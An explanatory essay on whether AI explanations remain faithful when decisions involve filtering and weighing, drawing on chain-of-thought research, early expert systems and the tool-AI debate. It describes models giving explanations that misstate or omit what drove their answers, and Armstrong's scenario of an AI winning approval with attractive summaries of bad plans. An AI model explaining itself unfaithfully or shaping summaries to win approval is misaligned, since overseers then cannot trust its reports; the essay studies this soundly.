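# Whether AI explanations stay faithful when a task requires weighing and filtering many considerations

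## What is a faithful explanation, and what does filtering add?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their answers in ordinary prose. Such an explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

For a simple task, a reader can often check an explanation against what happened. If a program reports that it put the red block on the blue one, the reader can check where the blocks are, and if an answer comes from a passage, the reader can find the sentence that supports it. An explanation of a public policy choice is harder to check, because whoever chooses must reject most of the options and weigh the rest on several criteria at once, and much of that work leaves no record for a reader to inspect. Researchers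 disagree about whether explanations of such judgements can be faithful, and about whether the obstacle is only length or something more fundamental.

A good deal of current research depends on models' explanations being faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that deal with models' written reasoning. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if that reasoning were not a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

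### How a model writes an answer and a reason

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through the layers of a neural network, which computes a probability for every possible next token. This is called a *forward pass*. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The network produces no text during a forward pass, so if it compares or discards options there, it does so in numbers that ordinary readers don't see.

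Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. The chain can work like scratch paper because the model processes the text it has already written each time it adds more. For example, a model that has written that 5² + 12² is 169 can use that result when it takes the square root. An *after-the-fact explanation* is written after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce that answer. It may still describe the process correctly, but coming after the answer does not make that likely.

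In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt a model's explanations. They argue that the model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about how that process ran. The claim of no access is a little too strong, because later passes can reuse some of the numbers that earlier passes computed. But a model can predict likely text without using those numbers to describe itself accurately, and a description borrowed from human writing will often work just as well.

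In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. By contrast, when the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an intermediate step from its written explanation, the square root of 64, represented inside the network. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so neither result is a complete account. Still, the addition case is a reason not to assume that explanations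 of easy tasks are faithful.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software that predates today's chatbots. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

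On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, people cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. A reader who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Checking whether explanations help people do their jobs also measures plausibility, though this is less obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct outputs, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached those outputs.

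An explanation can also be faithful when the decision it explains is wrong. A model can reach a bad decision for bad reasons and report those reasons accurately, and that report would still be useful to an auditor.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a persistent critic will find an input on which it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which might vary between tasks. For example, a method could be faithful enough for judging whether a film review is favourable but not for answering questions. We can ask in the same way whether it is faithful enough for a task that involves weighing and discarding considerations.

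### Two demands that often get confused

Critics who call an explanation unfaithful may mean either that the answer did not depend on the stated reasons or that the explanation left out something important that influenced the answer. Suppose a model works through the geometry of a triangle, then copies a wrong total from a line planted in the question. The first complaint would apply because the answer did not depend on the geometry. The second would apply if the model used its stated reasons but was also swayed by a remark about what an expert thinks, which its explanation didn't mention.

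It helps to give the demands names: *dependence*, that the answer rests on the stated reasons, and *completeness*, that no important influence goes unmentioned.

Barez and colleagues ask for both. They want a chain of thought to give the causes that mattered and how those causes combined, but it need not record every internal computation. They also want each step to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this is not strictly necessary, since a model can itself reason badly. Their treatment of the addition case shows that these demands are easy to confuse. They class it as a failure of completeness because the model left out its shortcuts. But the model also described carrying the 1, a procedure the researchers did not find, and that looks more like a false statement than an omission. *Would this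 change your answer?* (2026) separates chains of thought that give a wrong cause from those that contain nothing false but omit important parts of the decision.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put the distinction into mathematics. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer should travel through the chain, from P to C to A, with no shortcut from P straight to A. They set three conditions:

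- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. H measures uncertainty, so someone who has read only the chain should have little doubt about the answer.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I measures shared information, so once someone has read the chain, the prompt should add almost nothing to their ability to predict the answer.
- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C, so changing the chain changes the answer.

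Necessity means that the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Establishing this requires an intervention, because a transcript alone can't show it. The conditions are logically independent, so a chain can be necessary and still omit information that matters.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found chains of roughly that kind. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Where the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many of the settings they tried, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so some of the chains had affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

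Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an explanation that omits something may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because prose has to compress a computation spread across the whole network. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question, one model mentioned a hint from a professor in at least one chain for about 90% of questions. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares. The point about compression is fair, but someone who receives a single explanation still needs to know whether the missing item decided the outcome.

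### What filtering adds

*Filtering* means reducing many options or pieces of evidence to the few that count. One way is a *screening rule*, a cut-off that removes an option however well it does on other criteria. Another is weighing. Each criterion gets a *criterion weight*, a number for how much it counts, and each option gets a score:

score = sum of (weight × rating) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

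Here r₁ is the option's rating on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. A strong rating can make up for a weak one in a weighted sum, but not under a screening rule.

In an invented example, a city rates six traffic policies from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and two processes each choose among them. Process 1 drops every policy that scores below 5 on public support, then applies weights of 0.4 to traffic reduction, 0.2 each to affordability and fairness, and 0.1 each to speed and public support. Process 2 has no cut-off and gives all five criteria a weight of 0.2.

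| Policy | Traffic reduction | Affordability | Fairness | Speed | Public support | Score with Process 1 weights | Score under Process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 9 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 (dropped) | 6.0 |
| Bus lanes | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | **6.7** | **6.8** |
| Metro line | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Parking fees | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 (dropped) | 6.2 |
| Cycle network | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
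| Road widening | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

For bus lanes, the Process 1 sum is 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.7. Bus lanes win under both processes. Under Process 1, they win only because the cut-off removed the congestion charge, which would have scored 6.9. Under Process 2, they win outright, 0.6 ahead of parking fees.

Suppose the city publishes one sentence: "Bus lanes offer the best balance." This explanation is plausible, but it fits both processes, so the reader can't tell which one produced the decision. The difference matters to anyone who wants to contest it. A supporter of the congestion charge would have good reason to challenge the cut-off in Process 1, but Process 2 has no cut-off.

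Publishing the weights would not show how the city decided, either. Under Process 1, the city could truthfully report that public support has a weight of only 0.1, the joint lowest, and readers would not guess that low support had eliminated the leading option. That 0.1 is a *stated weight*, the weight the decider reports. An *inferred weight* is one an observer estimates from the decider's choices. Someone who saw unpopular policies lose year after year would probably infer a much larger weight for public support.

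The sentence also shows a gap in the formal conditions. Suppose a model wrote it as its chain of thought and then answered "bus lanes". The chain would be sufficient, since it reveals the answer. It would be complete in the sense of Jia and colleagues, since the prompt would add nothing to a prediction of the answer. If the model based its answer on the sentence, the chain would be necessary too. The chain can meet all three conditions without mentioning the cut-off, because they track whether information passes through the text. A chain can state the result of a long selection without giving any of the reasons for it.

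An outsider cannot always work out the process from the decisions alone. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness rest on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. One table of ratings cannot show that two processes are the same, since two different processes agree on the table here. More tables would help, and changing a single rating is enough to separate these two. This is the idea behind a *counterfactual test*, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But even agreement on every possible table would not prove the processes identical. A program that computed the weighted sums would always agree with one that looked up each winner in an enormous stored list.

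In this example, a faithful explanation is easy to write because the process consisted of explicit rules. For Process 1, it would be enough to give the weights and say, "We dropped every policy with support below 5, and bus lanes had the highest weighted score of those that remained." A language model that recommends bus lanes may have followed no such rules, and there are two broad views of what that means for its explanations.

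The *scale view* is that complex judgements need longer or better explanations of the same sort as simple ones. The program that the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky sketched in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) reflects this view. It scores every possible action and reports the best through an interface that people can question. The *regime view* is that people or machines make some judgements in a way that no readable series of sentences can faithfully capture. This is a stronger claim than the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which argues that reporting the reasons is not trivial, since the chess computer Deep Blue's "why" is a search tree of billions of move sequences.

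## Why could early programs explain what they did?

Some programs older than Deep Blue worked through trees small enough to print, and they explained themselves by looking up what they had done. Deep Blue's search tree was far too large to read.

### SHRDLU and its stored goals

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English commands to move blocks and pyramids in a simulated scene. It turned each command into a goal and broke that goal into smaller ones. For example, to grasp a block, it first had to empty its simulated hand and clear the top of the block. Clearing the top could mean grasping something else and putting it on the table.

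In Winograd's sample session, the user tells the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid is sitting on the smaller red block, so the program moves it out of the way. Leaving out the other branches, its goals were:

- Stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube
  - Put the red cube on the large green cube
    - Clean off the red cube
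      - Get rid of the green pyramid

Later, the user asks why the program picked up the pyramid, and it answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. The user keeps asking why, and each answer gives the next goal up: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green cube, to build the stack. The last answer is "Because you asked me to," since the program had no goal above building the stack.

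The program took these answers from a record. Whenever it finished one of its larger goals, it stored an event with a start time, an end time and a reason. The reason was the nearest recorded goal above that one in the tree. To answer "why?", the program looked up the reason and put it into English with a template. The template for putting one thing on another was the verb, the first object, the word "on" and the second object. To answer "how?", the program listed the goals one level down.

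These answers are faithful because the goal SHRDLU gives is the one that triggered the action. The program looked up the goal in the record instead of guessing, and it could give no explanation when the record was empty. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it never dropped, it replied that it could not explain "a non-existent event".

The record was selective, though. SHRDLU did not store individual hand movements, or even the fact that it had picked up the pyramid, which it deduced from a record of putting the pyramid somewhere else. It also kept no reasons for choosing one option over another. The user had allowed either a green cube or a pyramid, and Winograd notes that the program chose a green cube with nothing on top, but a stored event had no place for the options the program passed over. If a planned move got in the way of a later goal, the program erased the move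 from the plan and tried something else.

### MYCIN and its rules

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and how to treat it. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules. Each rule's conclusion had a *certainty factor*, a number that showed how strongly the rule supported it, with 1 meaning definite.

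MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could identify one, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. Eventually it reached a condition it had to ask the doctor about. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the program stored all this in a "history tree", which listed each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded.

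The doctor could type WHY to move up the tree or HOW to move down it. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. It has already established three facts about the organism, including its shape. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, those facts strongly suggest (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the next goal, to identify the organism, and the rule that would use the family to do so. The doctor then types HOW to ask how MYCIN established two of those facts. MYCIN traces one to another rule, and for the other it prints "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor answered.

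MYCIN could also explain some of its rejections, because it could report filtering done by an explicit rule. When a rule failed, the history tree showed which condition had failed, so a doctor could ask why the program had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN's record was better than SHRDLU's in this respect.

According to *History*, a chapter on how expert systems explained themselves, MYCIN's explanation system could not, however, explain how the program chose a drug, a step the programmers had written directly in the programming language LISP instead of in rules. This step was the part of MYCIN most like choosing a policy, since it had to pick from a list of possible treatments.

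Long chains of rules caused another problem, because a full replay could make the important steps hard to find. TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, let users shorten an explanation by typing a number after WHY. It gave more weight to less certain steps and no weight to steps with a certainty factor of 1, in order to drop those that were true by definition. But a rule that excludes something for certain also has a factor of 1 and may decide the case, so a short explanation could leave out the step that ruled out an option.

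*History* also describes the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which advised on doses of a heart drug and explained itself by translating its own code into English. Sometimes the code used a method that doctors would not recognise, so a translation would not have helped them. In those cases, the programmers attached English comments for the program to display. These explanations were faithful only if the comments were accurate, because a wrong comment would not have changed the advice.

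### What MYCIN's replay left out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. The rules gave good advice, but they turned out to be poor teaching material. Clancey explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983. One of the main examples is a rule about alcoholism, which has five conditions:

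1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN checked a rule's conditions from top to bottom and stopped at the first one that failed, so their order mattered, even though the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic. Clancey calls the fourth condition a *screening clause*, although it looks like medical evidence about age. It is there because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, and it stops MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking. (A screening clause saves a question, unlike the screening rule defined earlier, which removes an option.) MYCIN could print the condition but had no record of its purpose.

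The order of the first three conditions also makes the program establish that there is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then look for the particular organism. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy, and a teacher would want to explain it. But MYCIN stored the strategy only in the order of the conditions, so WHY could not display it.

Sometimes MYCIN had no strategy behind the order of its questions. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A faithful answer to "Why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" might be that the alcohol rule had a lower number. A student watching the program could easily mistake the order for medical judgement.

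Clancey found a similar problem with the certainty factors. In rules about causes of disease, this number generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. Suppose MYCIN gives an organism a certainty factor of 0.3. The organism may be fairly likely, or unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. An expert had weighed the two considerations before writing the rule, and the program stored only the result.

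Even a rule that MYCIN could quote in full might be hard to understand. One screening rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls being puzzled enough by this rule to write an essay in 1975 on why it was so hard to understand. The rule did not give its reason or say when to break it. Tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows to break the rule when an infection might kill the child, because that matters more than stained teeth.

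MYCIN's explanations pass the test of dependence, since the program did use the rules it printed, but they are incomplete. Most of what they leave out is the filtering: why the program asked one question before another, why it skipped some questions, and how an expert had balanced likelihood against danger.

Much of the missing material could still be written down. Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which stored its strategy separately from its medical facts. One of its rules for pursuing a diagnosis, for example, was to consider unusual causes if there were any. The work took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules. It was possible because they had put the strategy into those rules and could help reconstruct it.

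### Marking the passage that supports an answer

Neural networks have no list of rules to replay. For questions about a text, researchers instead had the model explain its answer by marking the words or sentences that support it.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released a benchmark for testing these markings. It combines seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting text. The tasks include answering questions about a passage, checking claims against sources and judging whether a film review is favourable. Comparing a model's markings with the human ones tests whether they are plausible. To test whether they are faithful, the benchmark deletes text and measures how the model's confidence in its original answer changes:

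comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the marked text

sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with only the marked text

A good marking has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed that text, and *low* sufficiency, because the marked text is enough by itself. (The second name is confusing, since a low score means that the text is sufficient.)

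Suppose a model reads a passage about a bridge and is 90% confident that the bridge opened before 1940. These invented figures show three possible results:

| Marked text | Confidence with full text | Without marked text | With only marked text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sentence that gives the opening date | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| One of two sentences that give the date | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
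| A sentence about the paint | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the marked sentence is enough to support the answer, but the model can do without it because the date also appears elsewhere, so the benchmark needs both measures.

DeYoung and colleagues tried several ways of finding the important words. One used *attention*, the weights that a network gives to different words as it combines them. Another, called LIME, makes many altered copies of the text and estimates how much each word affects the output. For a set of reading questions that require information from several sentences, they compared both with random scores. All three rows describe the same model, and the deletion measures are averages over different amounts of text:

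| Method | Agreement with human markings | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with the human markings, but deleting the words it picked affected the model barely more than deleting random words. LIME's words matched the human markings less closely, but deleting them changed the answer much more. LIME had some advantage because it finds words by altering the text, as the test does. Still, the attention result is a clear case of an explanation that was more plausible than faithful.

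Another approach was to build the marking into the system. One network selects some of the text, and a second network answers from that text alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these systems as "inherently faithful" because we know exactly what text the second network received. But the first network processes the whole document and discards most of it, and the marking doesn't explain how it chose what to keep, which may be most of the task when the document is long.

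The two-network design sometimes reduced accuracy as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, one such system scored 0.88 at checking claims, about the same as a model that read everything, which scored 0.87. On film reviews, it scored 0.86 and the other model scored 0.97. A claim may rest on a single sentence, while a review often mixes praise and criticism, so selecting a few sentences may have done more harm there. However, the systems differed in other ways, and another that could select individual words scored about 0.92 on the reviews. These models date from 2019 and were far weaker than today's.

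### What made these tasks easy to narrate

The successful explanations covered only a few steps. A SHRDLU user could trace a moved pyramid back to the original command in five answers. People had also given the steps names. MYCIN's rules used about 60 basic elements, each with a template for putting it into English. Finally, the explanations could be checked against a stored event or a sentence in the passage.

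The explanations had gaps where one of these was missing. MYCIN's drug selection had no rules to print, and SHRDLU kept no record of the options it passed over. A language model has no such list of goals unless it writes one out, even when the task is moving blocks. A policy choice may involve many steps, some of which nobody has named or recorded, and supporters of the scale and regime views disagree about how much that matters.

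## Are complex judgements harder to explain in degree or in kind?

Much of this dispute took shape in 2011 and 2012, before language models could write useful explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He thought an AI that only reported plans would be much safer than one that carried them out. This claim is mainly about safety, but it depends on people understanding the reports, so his critics soon discussed the AI's explanations too.

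### An AI that works like Google Maps

Karnofsky described the idea in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and the two published them in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The user would give the AI a goal, and the AI would return instructions for reaching it, along with tools for seeing the likely results at each stage. A user who disliked part of the plan could add a constraint and get a new plan, just as a driver can ask Google Maps for a route along a particular road.

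He also sketched the program in pseudocode, an outline that shows a program's steps but isn't ready to run. In plain English, the steps are:

1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a scoring function.
2. Take one possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if its score is the highest so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible action.
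5. Report the action with the highest score.

The program reports the action a that maximizes U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f predicts an outcome and U scores it.

The report would split the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. In the 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky added that it should cover other actions that scored well. If the city with six traffic policies had such a program, it could publish all six scores, and a resident could ask what would happen with a smaller budget. On the scale view, a choice among 600 policies on 50 criteria would just need a longer report and a better interface.

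The proposal works only if the AI has a list of scored actions to report. Karnofsky suspected that any intelligent system has to consider several actions and score them before it acts, though he was not highly confident.

People given a list of scores will still want to know where a score came from. Suppose the program predicts that bus lanes will cut traffic by a fifth. That figure comes from the prediction function, which Karnofsky thought was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn called the function "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. He was worried about side effects from running it, but it also hides the reasoning behind predictions, because the interface would display them without showing how the program reached them. Karnofsky replied that the function could be a formula modelled on human prediction and run on better hardware.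 That would do little to make its predictions explainable, since people often can't say how they predict things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, objected to the loop over all possible actions. He pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that Google Maps doesn't check every route. He would build such a program with a method like A* search, which uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore. A faster version may miss the best route and guarantees only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. The route it shows therefore depends partly on how it limits the search. If a driver asks why the program rejected the coast road, the program may never have examined that road.

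The problem is worse for policies, since nobody can list them all. Yudkowsky expected a general planner's answer to depend both on the user's goal and on which sorts of answer the system could easily generate. Much of the filtering would then happen before scoring, so Karnofsky's interface could show nothing about the options that were never scored. SHRDLU had a similar gap. A program could log its whole search, but the log might be as unreadable as Deep Blue's.

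In the comments, Karnofsky argued from experience with ordinary software. He could not have made sense of a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map helped him understand its predictions and the reasoning behind them. He said programmers had repeatedly found ways to make such calculations understandable, and he saw no clear reason why they would stop. Yudkowsky answered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good tools for doing so and said he might look into it.

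The route map is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the route reaches the destination, and a driver can compare the journey time with other routes. Those are good reasons to take the route, but they don't explain how the program found it. Designers also worked out by hand how to present routes, which are unusually easy to draw and, unlike a housing policy, can be checked by glancing at a map.

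### Who checks the summary?

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, replied to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents* that the best plan for ending disease would probably be a long list of actions, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People could not judge the plan without a summary, so the AI would need a standard for good summaries. If the standard was that people approved of them, the AI could score well by attaching an attractive description to a terrible plan. This would select for plausible explanations, whether or not they were faithful.

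People could not solve this by choosing the summaries they preferred, because they wouldn't know what the summaries described. They could train the AI on toy problems they understood, but good summaries of those would not guarantee good summaries of plans that affect everyone. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

Another objection on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, was that describing such a calculation in terms people understand would take great intelligence. The part of the AI that wrote the summary would then be a complex system too, and users would have no explanation of how it chose what to include.

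Given these objections, people can't simply trust the summary, but an accurate one may still exist. People can also use counterfactual tests to check some summaries without knowing how the AI wrote them.

In the comments on *Tools versus agents*, a defender of Karnofsky said that the individual numbers in a spam filter mean little to a person, but engineers know how the method works and what to adjust. Another commenter replied that this kind of filter was unusually transparent, and that an engineer seeking better accuracy would probably switch to a method that was harder to interpret. In any case, an engineer can know how a filter works in general without knowing why it blocked a particular email.

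### Reasoning in small steps

Researchers at Ought, a nonprofit that built reasoning tools with language models, proposed splitting a task into small steps that people could read and check, so that no separate summary would be needed. Each step would run without access to the wider context. One task was to find out whether the study in a medical paper used a placebo and, if so, what it was. One step might find the passage about the control group, and another might read only that passage and name the placebo.

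Each step can use only what it receives, so anything from the rest of the task that affects it has to pass through the record. The record would therefore be the reasoning itself. Ought's researchers wanted the record to be readable, complete and causally responsible for the answer. They also wanted answers at least as good as those from a system that had learned the whole task at once.

If this works for policy choices, it strongly supports the scale view, because it turns one complex judgement into many simple ones. But a step such as "Decide whether the loss of trade is a serious objection" still requires a judgement, and splitting it further may not remove that need. At least one supporter of the general approach came to think the steps would have to be tiny, and the structure connecting them might be almost incomprehensible even with a long explanation.

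### AlphaGo's feel for a position

Jan Kulveit argued in *Limits to Legibility* (2022) that some reasoning is hard to explain. His example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which combined a tree search with a neural network. The search explores sequences of moves, which a Go player can read as an argument, such as "if Black plays here, White plays there". The network rates how promising a position is, and Kulveit compares this rating to a feeling. The rating reflects a huge number of games, and nobody can easily say how it depends on any of them. A Go player could therefore follow AlphaGo's search, but not how it rated positions, which was the most important part of its reasoning.

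The problem affects the search tree as well as the ratings. AlphaGo also used what it had learned to choose which moves to explore, so the tree it could show was already filtered.

Programmers could easily make AlphaGo find and display a few continuations that turned out as its network predicted, and this would look like an explanation. The continuations would be legal and might convince a good player. But they wouldn't show what produced the network's rating, because the program would have picked them for agreeing with it.

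Kulveit thinks people do this too. Someone reaches a conclusion by intuition, then thinks of an argument for it. The conclusion can survive even if a friend refutes the argument, which suggests it never rested on the argument. But sometimes the person gives up the conclusion. In one of Kulveit's examples, a person feels that a productivity system won't help an acquaintance. When a friend asks why, the person cites some weak studies. The friend criticises them, and the person abandons a judgement that may have been right.

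Kulveit's preferred answer is that the feeling comes from meeting about a hundred similar people, and that feelings like it have been right more than half the time. This may well be faithful, since it correctly reports that an intuition decided the matter, and it gives some grounds for trusting that intuition. But it leaves out which facts about the acquaintance mattered. A resident who got this kind of answer from a city planner would know how much to trust the planner, but not what to challenge.

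Requiring reasons for decisions can also make the decisions worse. A Go master who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would play worse, and so would AlphaGo if it spent more of its computing power on search and used the network less. Many decisions are easier to make than to justify, and some AI safety researchers call this the *legibility penalty*. They expect it to matter less in mathematics and programming, where people can trust a result regardless of how it was found. They also warn that if developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning may become less like ordinary language, because a denser style can carry more information, including loose correlations that people have no words for.

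The legibility penalty means that a system required to give its reasons might make worse decisions. Supporters of the scale view can accept that, since the penalty does not make faithful explanation impossible.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a similar point about people in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others, but we usually can't say how. Polanyi discussed a partial exception, a method police had begun to use in which a witness combined pictures of noses, mouths and other features into a reasonable likeness. The pictures let witnesses convey knowledge they could not have put into words, but they still couldn't say how they matched a remembered nose to a picture of one.

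### Explanations that lose detail

Between the two views is the position that Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, sets out. An explanation translates a computation into terms that people use, and it also compresses it. Too much information overwhelms readers, so an explanation can't usefully grow beyond a certain size. Models can keep growing:

compression ratio = information in the computation ÷ information in the explanation

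If the information in a computation grows a hundredfold and the explanation stays at 200 words, the ratio of information to words also grows a hundredfold, so the explanation leaves out more. Pictures can sometimes convey more than text, but readers can take in only a limited amount from them too.

This is a steady loss with no sharp boundary, which fits the scale view. But Sarkar doubts that longer explanations will be enough as models grow more complex. For models as complex as a human brain, he expects people to get satisfactory explanations of some outputs but not others, which is closer to the regime view.

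The argument is weak because a reader doesn't need most of the missing detail. Sarkar notes that physicists can describe the flow of a liquid without mentioning its particles, and that people usually want to know why one thing happened *instead of another*, so a few causes may be enough. Suppose a small model and a large one both recommend bus lanes because the same cut-off eliminated the congestion charge. One sentence explains both decisions equally well, even though the compression ratio is much higher for the large model. A bigger model is harder to explain only if it uses more considerations or combines them in more complicated ways.

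Some of Sarkar's examples are too optimistic in another way. An employee says they were late because the bus didn't come, and a man says he bought flowers because they reminded him of his husband. Both explanations are plausible, and the one about the bus is easy to check, but the man could be wrong about why he bought the flowers.

### Understanding that runs one way

Economists usually assume that people who know different things can still describe the world to one another. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise, but each knows what the other means by a rise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier thinks AI could break this assumption. He describes *asymmetric understanding*, where an AI agent can anticipate how people will respond, but people can't interpret the agent's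 decision rule in the concepts they have, "even in principle". This is one of the strongest statements of the regime view.

Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question. You understand something if learning more about how it works underneath would not change your answer. Let M be your model of the thing and M′ any correct, more detailed version of that model. You understand it if, for every change i that the question covers,

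‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

Here a is the answer, and ε is the largest difference that doesn't matter for the question.

In the traffic example, suppose the city used Process 1, with its cut-off for public support, but a resident believes it used the equal weights of Process 2. The resident correctly expects bus lanes to win. If public support for the congestion charge then rises from 3 to 5, the resident still expects bus lanes to win, by 6.8 to 6.4. But the charge now passes the cut-off and beats bus lanes by 7.1 to 6.7. The resident predicted the result from the original table correctly but did not understand the decision well enough to predict the effect of this change.

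Brunnermeier's definition of understanding does not require a full account of the mechanism. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and researchers explained how it works only in 1971. The explanation did not change how doctors prescribed the drug, so on this definition they already understood it well enough. Brunnermeier thinks that AI agents may be different because, unlike aspirin, they adapt and act strategically. A rough summary of what an agent has done may not predict what it will do next.

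Brunnermeier's main example of asymmetric understanding is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. Brunnermeier concedes that the asymmetry disappeared once they understood the move's logic. The move is therefore a poor example of something that people can't understand even in principle. He later says, more cautiously, that the asymmetry lasts only while the decision rule remains unexplainable "in practice". He also presents his scenario as an extreme one that central banks should prepare for.

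Supporters of the regime view can reasonably reply that the commentators learned why Move 37 was good, but not how AlphaGo's network had come to favour it. Like the route map, their explanation justified the answer but may not have described the process that produced it.

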